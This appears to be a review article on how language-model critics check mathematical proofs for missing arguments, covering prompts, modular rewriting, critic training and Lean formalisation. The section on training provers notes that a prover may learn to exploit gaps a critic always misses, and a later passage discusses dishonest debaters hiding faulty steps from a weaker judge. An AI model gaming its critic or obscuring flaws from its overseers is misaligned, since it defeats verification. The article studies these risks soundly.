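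The two results also concern different proofs, so they don't give a general rate of mislabelling. They do suggest reading a sample of false alarms before concluding that a critic has become too strict. TPR can fall because the critic raises nonsense objections, as with Qwen3-30B, where 18 of 20 were nonsense, or because it finds errors the graders missed, and these cases call for different responses.

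### Which mistake costs more?

How much each kind of mistake matters depends on how many of the proofs are sound and on what happens after the verdict. The table applies Kong and colleagues' eight-run rates to two hypothetical sets of 1,000 proofs. One resembles attempts at a hard problem, which mostly fail, and the other resembles careful work that mostly succeeds.

| Pile | Sound and accepted | Flawed and accepted | Sound and rejected | Flawed and rejected |
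|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sound, 900 flawed | 79 | 135 | 21 | 765 |
| 900 sound, 100 flawed | 715 | 15 | 185 | 85 |

**Choosing a proof to publish.** On a hard problem, missed flaws do most of the damage. In the first pile, 135 of the 214 accepted proofs are flawed. Rejecting 21 sound proofs does little harm because 79 others remain and the prover can write more, so tolerating many false alarms for a higher TNR makes sense. But if a prover finds only one sound proof in weeks of computation, a false alarm could discard the whole result. Nie and colleagues' lenient policy for research problems suits that case.

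**Rewarding a prover in training.** Suppose the prover gets a reward of 1 whenever the critic accepts its proof. A sound proof earns TPR on average and a flawed one earns $1-\text{TNR}$, so the advantage of writing a sound proof is

$$\text{TPR}-(1-\text{TNR})=\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1.$$

A point of TPR adds as much to the advantage as a point of TNR. Kong and colleagues' critic gives an advantage of 0.58 with one run and 0.64 with eight. The strict prompt in Naik and colleagues' test would reduce the advantage by about 0.55 for GPT-5.2, which could leave the prover with little reason to write sound proofs.

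The average doesn't show which errors the prover can learn to exploit. If the critic misses a certain kind of gap only sometimes, the prover still risks losing its reward when it leaves one. If the critic misses that kind of gap in every run, the prover is rewarded each time and will probably write more of them. Consistent false alarms also affect what the prover learns, because a prover that loses its reward for omitting routine steps has an incentive to pad its proofs with trivial detail. Running the critic repeatedly does little about either problem.

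Consistent strictness does less harm when the goal is to compare provers. Guo and colleagues' three judges gave very different pass rates but ranked the provers in largely the same order.

**Helping a human reviewer.** In the second pile, 185 of the 270 rejections are wrong. A reviewer can dismiss a complaint about a routine step in seconds, but after dozens of false alarms may also dismiss a complaint that matters. Much depends on the quality of the complaints. In the hand-checked cases, GPT-5's objections pointed to something real 18 times out of 20, although all counted as false alarms, while Qwen3-30B's did so only twice.

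A reviewer who makes the final decision also needs the critic only to name the doubtful step and explain the doubt, not to give a verdict. A flaw the critic misses is then dangerous mainly if the reviewer skips that step because the critic didn't flag it.

In automated pipelines that revise a proof after every complaint, a false alarm can also lead the writer to damage a correct argument. Huang and Yang use the review step to delete unfounded complaints, and they encourage a writer that disagrees with a complaint to reword the passage, as an author might after a referee misreads a paper. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* reports that its revision loop sometimes turned correct solutions into incorrect ones. On the six problems of the 2025 IMO, progressive checking still raised Gemini 3 Pro's total from 13 to 22 points out of 42, but the model's score on the fifth problem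 fell from 6 to 4.

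## Which methods make a critic notice a missing argument?

A stricter prompt or more runs can make a critic reject more proofs without helping it see what a proof lacks. Researchers have also tried giving the critic a narrower task, rewriting the proof so that its gaps show, separating the search for errors from the decision about them, and training the critic on new kinds of examples. Their tests mostly count all kinds of errors together, so a good result shows that the critic detects errors better but only suggests that it notices more missing arguments.

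### Prompts that give the critic a task

In one of Naik and colleagues' examples, gpt-oss-120b accepted an incomplete case analysis because it filled in the missing part itself. Their Proof Repair prompt makes use of this tendency. It tells the critic to act as an editor and work out, for each step, what would have to change if the step were wrong. If the critic can name specific changes that would make the proof correct, it must reject the original. An argument that the critic would otherwise have filled in silently thus becomes a reason to reject the proof. With this prompt, gpt-oss-120b noticed the gap in the case analysis.

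It is less clear which repairs should count against a proof. Naik and colleagues describe the prompt as rejecting a proof that needs "non-trivial fixes", but the prompt they print doesn't say the fixes must be non-trivial. A critic that repairs the symmetry proof has to write a new argument, so the proof is rejected under both the description and the printed prompt. But a critic could repair the step "by AM-GM, $a+b+c\ge 3$" just by adding that the cube root of $abc$ is 1. That fix is trivial, so the proof passes under the description, while under the printed prompt the verdict depends on whether the critic thinks the proof needed the addition.

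The Strict Grader prompt is meant to suppress the habit instead, by telling the critic to pretend it knows little mathematics and not to fill in gaps. The critic quotes the proof a few sentences at a time, checking each passage for invalid inferences and unjustified claims until it reaches the end. Quoting should help with the symmetry step, because the critic has to examine the solver's sentence rather than its own proof of the same claim. It should help less with a forgotten case, because there is no sentence to quote.

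### Twelve prompts and a vote

Proof Repair and Strict Grader are two of twelve prompts that a coding agent wrote and revised. The agent aimed for at least one prompt to lead gpt-oss-120b to the right error in each of 140 flawed olympiad proofs. Together the twelve caught 137 errors (all but 5, according to the paper's introduction). The strictest single prompt caught 108.

The count of 137 caught errors is optimistic because the agent tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs. Models also did much of the marking. GPT-5 Mini wrote the description of each error, using a correct proof and the marking scheme, and Naik and colleagues checked 15 of these descriptions. Then gpt-oss-120b decided whether the critic's complaint matched the description. With the same prompts, the smaller gpt-oss-20b also caught 137 errors, but Qwen3.5-35B caught only 90.

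Some of the twelve prompts reject more than a third of sound proofs, so a critic can't reject every proof that one of them objects to. The agent therefore ran a second search, this time for prompts and a voting rule that would do well on both sound and flawed proofs. The resulting critic makes twelve calls. Five repeat a general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a specialised one, such as a check that the proof verifies the conditions of every theorem it uses. A proof passes if at least eight calls accept it.

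Under this rule, it takes five objections to reject a proof. If all five general calls accept, five of the seven specialised calls must object. A proof is therefore accepted when only one prompt exposes its gap, even though catching such gaps was the reason for using twelve different prompts. The final set excludes both Proof Repair and Strict Grader. It does include a skeptical prompt, but this version is much milder than its predecessor and accepts small gaps that a reader can easily fill.

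The vote still raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of olympiad proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs on which three runs agreed from 76.8% to 92.0%. On another set, gpt-oss-120b with the vote accepted 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the sound ones. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, called once, accepted only 5% of the flawed proofs.

Naik and colleagues also merged all twelve prompts into one long prompt and ran it once. It did about as well as an ordinary grading prompt, so having the critic check for each possible error separately apparently works better than listing them all in one prompt. But combining different critics doesn't always help. When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged several judges' scores to pick the best of eight proofs, the average generally did no better than the best single judge.

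### Rewriting the proof as modules

A missing argument is easier to notice when the proof marks where it should be. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* does this by rewriting the proof as a set of modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. A module can inherit premises from the theorem or proposition it belongs to, and it can use the conclusions of other modules as long as the dependencies are not circular.

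The procedure has four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as modules, and another call checks the rewrite against the original.
2. The critic checks one module at a time. It may assume the conclusions of other modules that this one uses, but it has to confirm that their premises hold here.
3. A calibrator, which is another call to the same model, reads the complaints and decides which are genuine errors in the original proof.
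4. The whole process runs several times, and a complaint from any run counts.

For example, one solution to the sixth problem of the 2024 IMO showed that a set $S$ can't contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma treated this as proof that all nonzero elements of $S$ have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set $\{1,-2\}$ has elements of both signs and contains no such pair. The two statements can be far apart in a long solution, but the module for the lemma put them side by side, and the critic flagged the jump.

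The format should also help critics notice unstated assumptions. In the plane-dual problem from *QEDBench*, for example, a module would list its premises about the graph, and the result it relies on would list connectedness as a premise. A critic that compares the two lists would find connectedness missing from the module's list.

The researchers prove that the text needed for each check doesn't grow with the length of the proof. If every premise list, conclusion and module proof has length at most $L$, and modules are nested at most $D$ levels deep, the critic needs a context of length at most

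$$c\,L\,(L+D+1)$$

for some constant $c$. This matters because models tend to get worse as their input gets longer. But the theorem concerns only the amount of text and assumes that someone has already produced a suitable rewrite. A critic can still misjudge a short module, and for the symmetry proof, which is one line long, the module is hardly easier to judge than the original.

### Results on three sets of proofs

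For *Hard2Verify*, the researchers compared this method with GPT-5.4 mini judging all the steps of a solution in one call. After eight runs, each method had found about 90% of the incorrect steps (recall). The module method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof, so a larger share of the steps it flagged were incorrect (higher precision).

The same number of runs doesn't mean the same amount of work. A solution had about ten modules on average, so a single run takes about ten calls to check the modules, about as many to check the rewrite, and at least two more. To test whether the extra calls explain the gain, the researchers had the critic judge each original step in its own call, with the whole solution in view. This critic needed six runs, or about 56 calls, to find as many incorrect steps as the ordinary critic found in one call, so splitting up the work was not enough to produce the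 gain. By contrast, a critic that read the rewritten proof in a single call did better than one that read the original.

Without the calibrator's judgement, the method did worse than the ordinary critic. The module critic reports even acceptable omissions, labelled as such, so a person or model has to sort them from the genuine gaps. On *Hard2Verify*, the calibrator's prompt also includes an instruction to count an unjustified claim as an error if the proof depends on it. The ordinary critic's prompt lacks this instruction, which may account for part of the method's advantage there.

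The second test used mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error and given its location in a revision note. The main text describes 100 papers with 109 known errors, while an appendix describes a final set of 35 papers. The module method found more of the errors than the ordinary critic and raised fewer complaints that matched no known error, but after eight runs both missed roughly 40% of the errors. The test compared only locations, so either method could get credit for naming the right lemma for the wrong reason. The measured precision is also a lower bound, because a real error that the authors never mentioned counts as a false complaint.

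The third test, on 16 First Proof submissions, required the critic to give the right reason for an error as well as the right place. The researchers used GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort and let it search the web for definitions and cited results. In a single run, the module method found 66% of the 24 errors from the referee reports, and 77% of its complaints were right. The ordinary critic found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its complaints were right. The gap in errors found, about 16 against 13, could easily be chance. With more runs, the module method reached 71%, while the ordinary critic hardly improved.

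At least one of the 24 errors is clearly a missing argument, because the solver asserted a claim about tropical linear spaces "without calculation or argument". The researchers don't separate missing arguments from false statements, so the results don't show whether the method finds both equally well.

### Can the rewriting repair the gap?

A model that rewrites a proof might add steps that were missing. Suppose a solver writes "clearly $a+b+c\ge 3$", and the rewriting model has to fill in the proof field of a module. The easiest way to produce a good-looking module is to write "by AM-GM". The critic would then approve an argument that the solver never gave.

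The rewriting prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization* tells the model not to repair or strengthen the proof, or to add justifications that the original lacks. In the *Hard2Verify* test, a separate model call then compares each rewritten module with the original, checking for added or dropped arguments and for claims that have become stronger or weaker. This call doesn't check whether the proof is correct. If it finds a discrepancy, the model has to write a new version.

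The model gets three attempts. If the check still objects after the third, the rewrite goes forward anyway, as long as a program can read its format. The calibrator could still catch the problem, because it sees the original solution and is told not to excuse a gap that the rewrite tried to repair. But a repaired module probably produces no complaint for the calibrator to examine, so the calibrator would have to find the gap in the original text, much as an ordinary critic does.

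When the researchers removed the faithfulness check, performance fell slightly and the cost fell by about a quarter. The small drop in performance could mean that the model seldom repairs gaps, or that the check seldom detects the repairs. To tell these apart, someone could delete a necessary argument from sound proofs, have the model rewrite them, and count how often it restores the argument.

The risk may have been greater in the First Proof test. To save money, the researchers used one rewrite of each submission for all the runs. If that rewrite closed a gap, the module checks in every run would have worked from the repaired version. In the *Hard2Verify* test, each run made a new rewrite, so a repair in one run might not appear in another.

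### Separating the search for errors from the judgement

Nie and colleagues' October 2026 paper starts from the observation that models can now write more candidate solutions to research problems than experts can read, and that most of these solutions are wrong. A useful critic should discard as many wrong solutions as possible and almost none of the few sound ones.

If a share $p$ of the solutions are sound, the number of solutions that experts have to read for each sound one they find is

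$$1+\frac{(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}{p\cdot\text{TPR}}.$$

Suppose 5% of solutions are sound, and a critic accepts 95% of the sound ones (its TPR) but rejects only 35.9% of the flawed ones (its TNR). Experts must then read about 14 accepted solutions for each sound one, counting the sound one itself. Raising the TNR to 58.0% at the same TPR cuts this to about 9.

These two TNRs come from their test on First Proof solutions. The lower one is for a vote of 16 judgements on the whole solution. The higher one is for a method that runs the same model in two separate roles, an error finder and a validator. The error finder first reads the whole solution. A model then splits the solution in two at a sensible boundary and splits each half again, and the error finder reads every part with the full solution in view, for up to seven readings in total. The validator judges each possible error 16 times, calling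 it "substantial" if it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one error received.

A single well-supported objection can therefore be enough to reject a solution, even if six of the seven readings missed the error. In Naik and colleagues' vote, the same objection would be outvoted. Relying on one objection is safe because the validator can dismiss it if it is wrong or trivial.

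The table gives the share of flawed solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected when it could wrongly reject at most 5% of the sound ones.

| Solutions | Vote on whole solutions | Separate finder and validator | The same, with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Olympiad-level problems from *Hard2Verify* | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

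On average across the three sets, experts would have to read 46% fewer flawed solutions than with the vote, and 57% fewer with the trained validator. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each method's rejection threshold using the solutions they tested it on. They chose the vote's threshold the same way, so the comparison is fairer than the individual figures.

Training the validator didn't help on *Hard2Verify*. Nie and colleagues explain that the untrained validator was already confirming nearly all the serious errors that the finder proposed. If so, the finder missed the error in most of the 15% of flawed solutions that were accepted, and a better validator wouldn't have caught those.

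Better searching might help a critic notice a missing argument. When the researchers replaced their error finder with the module checks from *Pseudo-Formalization* and kept their validator, the share of flawed *Hard2Verify* solutions rejected rose to 94.4%. A vote over the module-check verdicts, without the validator, rejected 89.6% of them. This suggests that rewriting a solution exposes errors that reading the original in parts does not. The set has only about 40 sound solutions, so the 5% limit allows one or two wrong rejections, and a change in one label could shift these percentages.

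With stronger models, the method also found mistakes in real research. Nie and colleagues ran it on 11 preprints from OpenAI and found a nontrivial mistake in each, which experts confirmed. The main results still held after correction. In a paper on a long-standing conjecture in number theory, it found a mistake that human readers and twelve rounds of review by other models had missed. These cases show that the method can find errors nobody planted, but we can't calculate a miss rate from them because nobody knows how many errors remain.

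### Rewarding the reason

Kong and colleagues tested whether a critic improves when its reward depends on its reasons as well as its verdict. They trained two copies of Intern-S2-Preview-35B on the same proofs. They rewarded one copy for the right verdict, and gave the other a larger reward if its explanation also matched an expert's notes, as judged by gpt-oss-120b.

| Critic | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
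| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reason | 66.1% | 72.1% |

Rewarding the verdict produced most of the gain in catching flawed proofs, but it also made the critic reject more sound ones. Rewarding the reason as well raised the share of flawed proofs caught (TNR) by another 4.8 points without lowering the share of sound proofs accepted (TPR). This supports the idea that training on verdicts alone teaches critics too little about where an argument fails. However, only about 60 of the 94 test proofs were flawed, so the extra gain comes to about three proofs. The comparison also scored only the verdicts, so it doesn't show whether rewarding the reason led to better reasons or helped the critic notice missing arguments in particular.

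The expert notes make this method expensive. The critic's full training set needed about 2,000 proofs that experts had read from beginning to end.

### Training on proofs with refilled steps

To get flawed proofs more easily, Yang and colleagues hid key steps in reference solutions and had a model fill them in. These proofs are useful for training a critic because the surrounding text contains no hint that anything is wrong. About 2,300 of the 20,904 training examples were made this way, and roughly 70% of those are flawed.

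Yang and colleagues used three models to label the proofs. The models gave five verdicts on each proof, and the researchers kept it only if all five agreed. People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, prompting method and model, and the researchers discarded the combinations that failed. Human labels matched the models' on 94.3% of the samples from the remaining combinations.

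This filter may remove the examples a critic most needs. If a gap is subtle enough that some of the five verdicts are wrong, the proof drops out of the training set. If all five are wrong, the proof is included with the label "valid", and the critic learns to accept it. The remaining gaps are mostly ones that current models already detect.

Training with a reward for the verdict had another problem. Early on, the critics tended to accept proofs, and an acceptance took much less text than a rejection, which has to explain what is wrong. Suppose one answer accepts a proof in 200 words and another rejects it in 1,800. If both answers have equal total weight in training, each word in the short answer counts nine times as much as a word in the long one, and Yang and colleagues found that this reinforced hasty acceptance. If each word has equal weight, the long answer gets 90% of the total, and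 the critics learned to ramble. The researchers combined the two rules, with 60% of the weight on the first, which in this example would give the short answer 34% of the total and the long one 66%.

Training raised the critics' accuracy on a test set of 238 human-labeled proofs from 71.6% to 76.8% for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 72.5% to 82.4% for the one with 32 billion. The smaller critic still accepted 43% of the proofs with incomplete logic.

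We don't know how much of this gain comes from the refilled proofs. When Yang and colleagues removed the variety in how they prompted models for proofs, accuracy fell by 6.9 points, the largest drop in their tests. But this change removed several methods at once and left only a third of the data. Nobody has trained one critic with the refilled proofs and another without them on the same amount of data.

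### Learning the look of a good proof

Mahdavi and colleagues found a reason to doubt what critics learn from verdicts. They trained Qwen3-30B on about 3,000 human-labeled proofs and tested it on harder proofs from recent competitions. With a middling prompt, training raised the share of accepted proofs that were valid from 23% to 54%, and the critic still accepted about 95% of the valid proofs.

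The critic then graded solutions to 19 difficult problems with known numerical answers. Half of the solutions had the right answer. If the critic had become better at following the mathematics, a larger share of the solutions it accepted should have been right. That share rose only from 60% to 63%, a change within the noise. The critic had mainly become stricter. By these figures, its acceptance rate fell from about 67% to 17% for right answers and from about 44% to 10% for wrong ones.

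Part of the drop on right answers could be justified, since many solutions with right answers have gaps. But the accepted solutions with wrong answers were still more than a third of the total, and the critic was wrong to accept them. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the critic learned to recognise the style of a poor proof, including missing justifications, without getting much better at judging the content. Such a critic would object to a bare "clearly $a+b+c\ge 3$" but might accept the symmetry argument, because it looks like a justification.

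Training data can encourage such shortcuts. On the same collection of labelled proofs, the researchers tested a rule that ignores the mathematics. It labels a proof incorrect if the problem mentions a triangle, and otherwise labels it correct only if the text contains three hyphens in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It did this well because models often fail at geometry, and one family of strong models happened to separate the parts of its proofs with hyphens.

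Mahdavi and colleagues also tested whether showing the critic what a complete proof should contain helps it notice missing arguments. Adding a marking scheme to the prompt helped little. For the untrained critic, the share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 23% to 24%. The best result, 60%, came from a critic that had trained without a marking scheme and received one only for the test. A proof can take a different route from the marking scheme, so a critic still has to work out whether the solver's own argument is complete.

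### Sending the step back to the author

A critic that can't tell whether a step is a harmless omission could ask the author to prove the step. If the author supplies a short, routine argument, the omission was probably acceptable, but if the author can't prove the step, the proof has a gap. For example, an author asked to justify "by AM-GM, $a+b+c\ge 3$" only has to point out that $\sqrt[3]{abc}=1$. To justify the symmetry claim, the author has to defend a rule that fails for $xy$ with $x+y=2$, or find a different proof.

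This test is better for improving a proof than for grading one. If a solver replaces the symmetry claim with AM-GM, the new proof is sound, but the original was still unjustified. To decide whether the original was complete, a grader would have to check that the new argument only fills in details of the old one.

Repeated requests also give a prover more chances to get past the critic. If a critic accepts one in four bad justifications, the chance that it accepts at least one of three independent bad attempts is $1-0.75^3$, or 58%. Huang and Yang's pipeline sends complaints back to the prover, which may be one reason they require five passing checks in a row. *Pseudo-Formalization* describes a related remedy by Dang and colleagues, who noticed that a grader in such a loop can overlook the same basic mistake in a whole family of attempts. They extract the lemmas the attempts rely on and have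 the model check each one in a fresh session.

The critic can also question each step of the new justification. If every step rests on ten smaller ones, three rounds of questions turn one step into a thousand. A critic that wrongly objects to one sound step in a thousand would then object to about 63% of sound arguments of this size. The questions have to stop at steps the intended reader would accept, so the critic still needs to know which steps those are.

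*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described a deeper difficulty. It concerns debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. One debater can challenge a step in the other's argument, and the debate then narrows to that step, continuing until it reaches something the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano argued that a dishonest debater can build a long argument whose faulty step neither side can find, so the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say where the argument goes wrong. In the example with a thousand small steps, a critic that knows where the fault is can reach it in three challenges, but a critic that has to guess would find a single fault only one time in a thousand.

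Obfuscation is less of a problem in proof review than in debate, because the burden of proof lies with the author. A reviewer can reject an argument that nobody has managed to check, even without pointing to an error. Reviewers who do this will also reject some sound proofs that are long or badly written.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a different debate procedure in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true, so it doesn't have to pick out the faulty step. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only under certain stability assumptions. Roughly, the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities. A long proof can easily violate this, since one false step among a thousand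 invalidates the proof but barely changes the average probability.

*Pseudo-Formalization* suggests training provers to write their proofs as modules, with every premise and conclusion stated. No other model would then have to rewrite the proof, so none could repair it by accident. If a proof field were empty or evasive, the critic would know that the prover had written it that way and which claim it was supposed to support.

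## Does checking in a formal language remove the problem?

A module written in ordinary language still needs a model to judge whether its proof is complete. In a formal language, a program checks the proof by applying fixed rules. The most popular such language is Lean, a proof assistant in which people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs for the software to check. A small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final check, which is the same whether a person, a model or a search program wrote the proof.

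### What Lean does with a missing step

Here is the symmetry proof in Lean:

```lean
theorem sum_ge_three (a b c : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (h : a * b * c = 1) : a + b + c ≥ 3 := by
  have smallest_when_equal : a + b + c ≥ 1 + 1 + 1 := by
    sorry
  linarith
```

The first two lines state the theorem. The line starting with `have` states the solver's claim that no choice gives a smaller sum than the symmetric one, and `linarith`, a routine for simple arithmetic, draws the conclusion. Lean has no rule called "by symmetry", so the solver can only put `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, under the claim. Lean prints a warning that the theorem uses `sorry`. Writing out the claim also shows that the solver did little beyond restating the theorem.

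To get rid of the warning, the solver can prove the claim, for example with the AM-GM inequality from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Lean won't apply AM-GM until it has a proof that the three numbers are non-negative, so the solver can't skip its conditions. The solver can also assume the claim, either by declaring it an axiom or by adding it to the hypotheses of the theorem being proved. Mathematicians sometimes do this openly. In the Lean code for *Expanders prevent Property (H)* (2026), a paper on the geometry of Banach spaces, one corollary takes a published theorem by Osajda as an explicit hypothesis.

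Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on. Reservoir, the registry of Lean packages, shows this list for a theorem about distances between points in the plane. It contains only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof uses no `sorry` and no extra axioms. An added hypothesis wouldn't appear in the list because it is part of the theorem's statement, so the reader has to look for it there.

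### Can models prove the steps that textbooks state in a line?

Lean rejects harmless omissions as well as genuine gaps, so someone has to fill in every detail. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui et al., 2026) measures how well models can do this. Steps from textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis were turned into 26,116 small Lean theorems. Each theorem has the facts available at that point in the solution as premises and the step's claim as its conclusion. In one example, the solution differentiates both sides of $f(x)=f(-x)$ to get $f'(x)=-f'(-x)$. The Lean version adds the premise that $f$ is differentiable and ends in `sorry`, which the model has to replace with a proof.

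The researchers tested three small models trained for Lean on the full set, and larger general models on a sample of 280 steps and the 280 exercises they came from. Each model had eight attempts at each theorem.

| Prover | Steps proved | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|
| *Full set* | | |
| Lean's standard automation | 11.2% | not reported |
| Kimina-Distill-8B | 32.0% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-7B | 33.3% | 3.3% |
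| Goedel-V2-8B | 35.4% | 4.3% |
| *Sample of 280* | | |
| Goedel-V2-8B | 39.3% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |

The textbook presents these steps as needing no further argument, but standard automation proves only one in nine. The steps may still be easy for a reader, because a Lean proof needs the exact names of library theorems and the conditions on signs, domains and convergence that analysis solutions often leave unstated. The strongest models proved seven steps in eight, so most of the steps are probably routine in the ordinary sense.

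A critic that accepted only the steps it could prove in Lean would reject many sound ones. The median exercise has seven steps. If a model proves each step with probability 87.9%, independently of the others, it proves all seven only about 40% of the time ($0.879^7$). Failures probably cluster in hard exercises, so the real share of exercises proved in full could be higher. Each of these theorems has a proof that Lean accepts, so every failure is a sound step that the critic would have rejected. Xie and colleagues didn't test invalid steps, so we can't tell from their results how many gaps such a critic would catch.

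The figures for whole exercises are much lower partly because the model has to find its own route. For a single step, the textbook solution already gives the route, and the model can use everything established earlier in it.

### Judging the statement instead of the proof

*Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) argues that researchers should put less effort into measuring how well models grade informal proofs. If someone translates a theorem faithfully into Lean, a model can search for a proof and Lean's kernel can check it without human grading. The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem is the one the mathematician meant, so a judge is needed for that. Miranda's main example is *QEDBench*, which rejected the formal route because of its annotation cost.

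This is a good argument when the question is whether a theorem is true. In the example above, a reader who trusts the kernel has to understand only the two lines that state the theorem, and a critic's tendency to accept gaps no longer matters. But the argument depends on formal proofs being practical to produce. Miranda calls writing the proof the tractable part, but in the *ProofGap* sample the best model proved only about a fifth of the textbook exercises. Xie and colleagues also cite MA-ProofBench, a benchmark on which several models wrote many correct proofs in ordinary language but almost none in Lean, even though experts had reviewed the Lean statements.

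These tests gave models short, separate attempts, but a company can spend far more on one result. In May 2026, a system built by the company Logical Intelligence formalised an entire ChatGPT-generated paper containing a counterexample. The mathematician who reported this, in a post that skybrian excerpts in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, had asked about a formal version less than a week before. So research mathematics is no longer out of reach for formal methods. Cost is still an obstacle for a referee with an ordinary paper, and for anyone checking thousands of attempts by a prover in training.

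Some people also need to know whether a particular written argument is complete. A teacher marking the symmetry proof, for example, already knows the theorem is true. Researchers want proofs they can learn from, and De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians can understand ordinary proofs and check them for themselves.

### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

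A model that translates a proof into Lean can correct errors along the way, as can a model that rewrites a proof into modules. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a short example, a written proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0$ for $x\ge -1$. The proof factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and claims that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, because at $x=0$ the polynomial is 1 and the product is $-1$. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean was right to accept that proof, but its acceptance doesn't show whether the written proof is correct.

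In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues found that parts of the accompanying Lean code prove different estimates from those in the paper. In Lemma 8.6, for example, the paper bounds $m$ derivatives of one function using $m+4$ derivatives of another, while the Lean version needs $m+5$. The Lean check therefore doesn't support the paper's sharper bound.

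The paper's argument for that bound is a few lines long and looks sound, given an earlier estimate in the paper. Four extra derivatives make the terms of a Fourier series shrink like $(1+|k|)^{-3}$, which is fast enough for the sum over a two-dimensional grid to converge. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The steps that differ from the Lean code need the same review as steps in any other paper.

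Authors can make that review easier by listing the differences between the paper and its formal version. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches its results to their Lean versions. The accompanying notes list a lemma that the formal proof doesn't need and omits, and a condition that requires degree at least 7 in Lean but at least 5 in the paper.

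### Assumptions inside a statement or a definition

If the solver adds the hypotheses $a=b$ and $b=c$ to `sum_ge_three`, the theorem becomes easy to prove without `sorry` or extra axioms, but it covers only the point where all three numbers are 1. The symmetry argument relies on the same restriction. Anyone who reads the hypotheses will notice the restriction.

An extra assumption is harder to notice in a definition than in the theorem statement. The solver could define "admissible" numbers as positive, equal and with product 1, and then prove that admissible numbers have a sum of at least 3. The theorem looks right unless the reader checks the definition, and a research formalisation can depend on a long chain of definitions.

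Even standard definitions can mislead. Mathlib sets the derivative of a function to 0 at any point where the derivative doesn't exist. Lean therefore accepts a proof that the derivative of $|x|$ at 0 is 0, although $|x|$ has no derivative there in the usual sense. An author who forgets to require differentiability can prove a statement that readers will misinterpret.

A formal statement can also be weaker than the result people have in mind. The theorem on Reservoir disproves a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points can be exactly one unit apart. According to its documentation, a related benchmark problem requires a stronger bound. The list of axioms would not reveal this difference.

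### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

In 1982, Alain Connes conjectured that certain infinite groups are determined by their group von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators built from the groups. The conjecture covers groups that are ICC, meaning that every conjugacy class except the identity's is infinite, and that have a strong rigidity property called Kazhdan's property (T). On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the conjecture by constructing infinitely many different groups of this kind with the same algebra.

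Jennifer Nielsen responded with a paper calling the disproof invalid. In the abstract, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, Nielsen reports tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of published Lean code and finding "two independent paths to failure". Nielsen also says that Lean versions of both objections compile with no errors and no `sorry`, and that the conjecture remains open.

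If the kernel is sound, two Lean files that it accepts can't prove contradictory statements about the same objects. So if both sides have code that passes, they must disagree about what the definitions and theorems mean, or about what follows from them in ordinary mathematics. The absence of `sorry` can't settle that disagreement, and someone has to check that both files describe the same groups and define the group properties in the usual way.

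The other evidence favours OpenAI's conclusion. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) independently constructs a different pair of groups that refutes the conjecture, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T). *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives another pair. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, records the conjecture as disproved.

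Zhou's construction and OpenAI's share an idea, so an error in that idea would affect both. Both build groups from a commutative group $D$ and a second group $H$ that acts on it. Each group's algebra depends only on how $H$ moves the points of a space built from $D$, not on how those points add. Zhou matches two different actions using the map $(z,y)\mapsto(z,\,y+R(z))$, where $R$ is quadratic. The map preserves volume, so the algebras agree even though it does not preserve addition. Zhou shows separately that the groups differ. This part of the proof takes about two pages, so specialists can check it without Lean.

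Even Zhou's result has been formalised only with assumptions. Zhou used Lean to check selected parts of the argument and cites published work for property (T) of one of the groups involved. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalised mathematics, lists a formalisation of the counterexample as "conditional". Mathematicians can ordinarily cite a published theorem without proving it, but in Lean someone has to prove the theorem or assume it.

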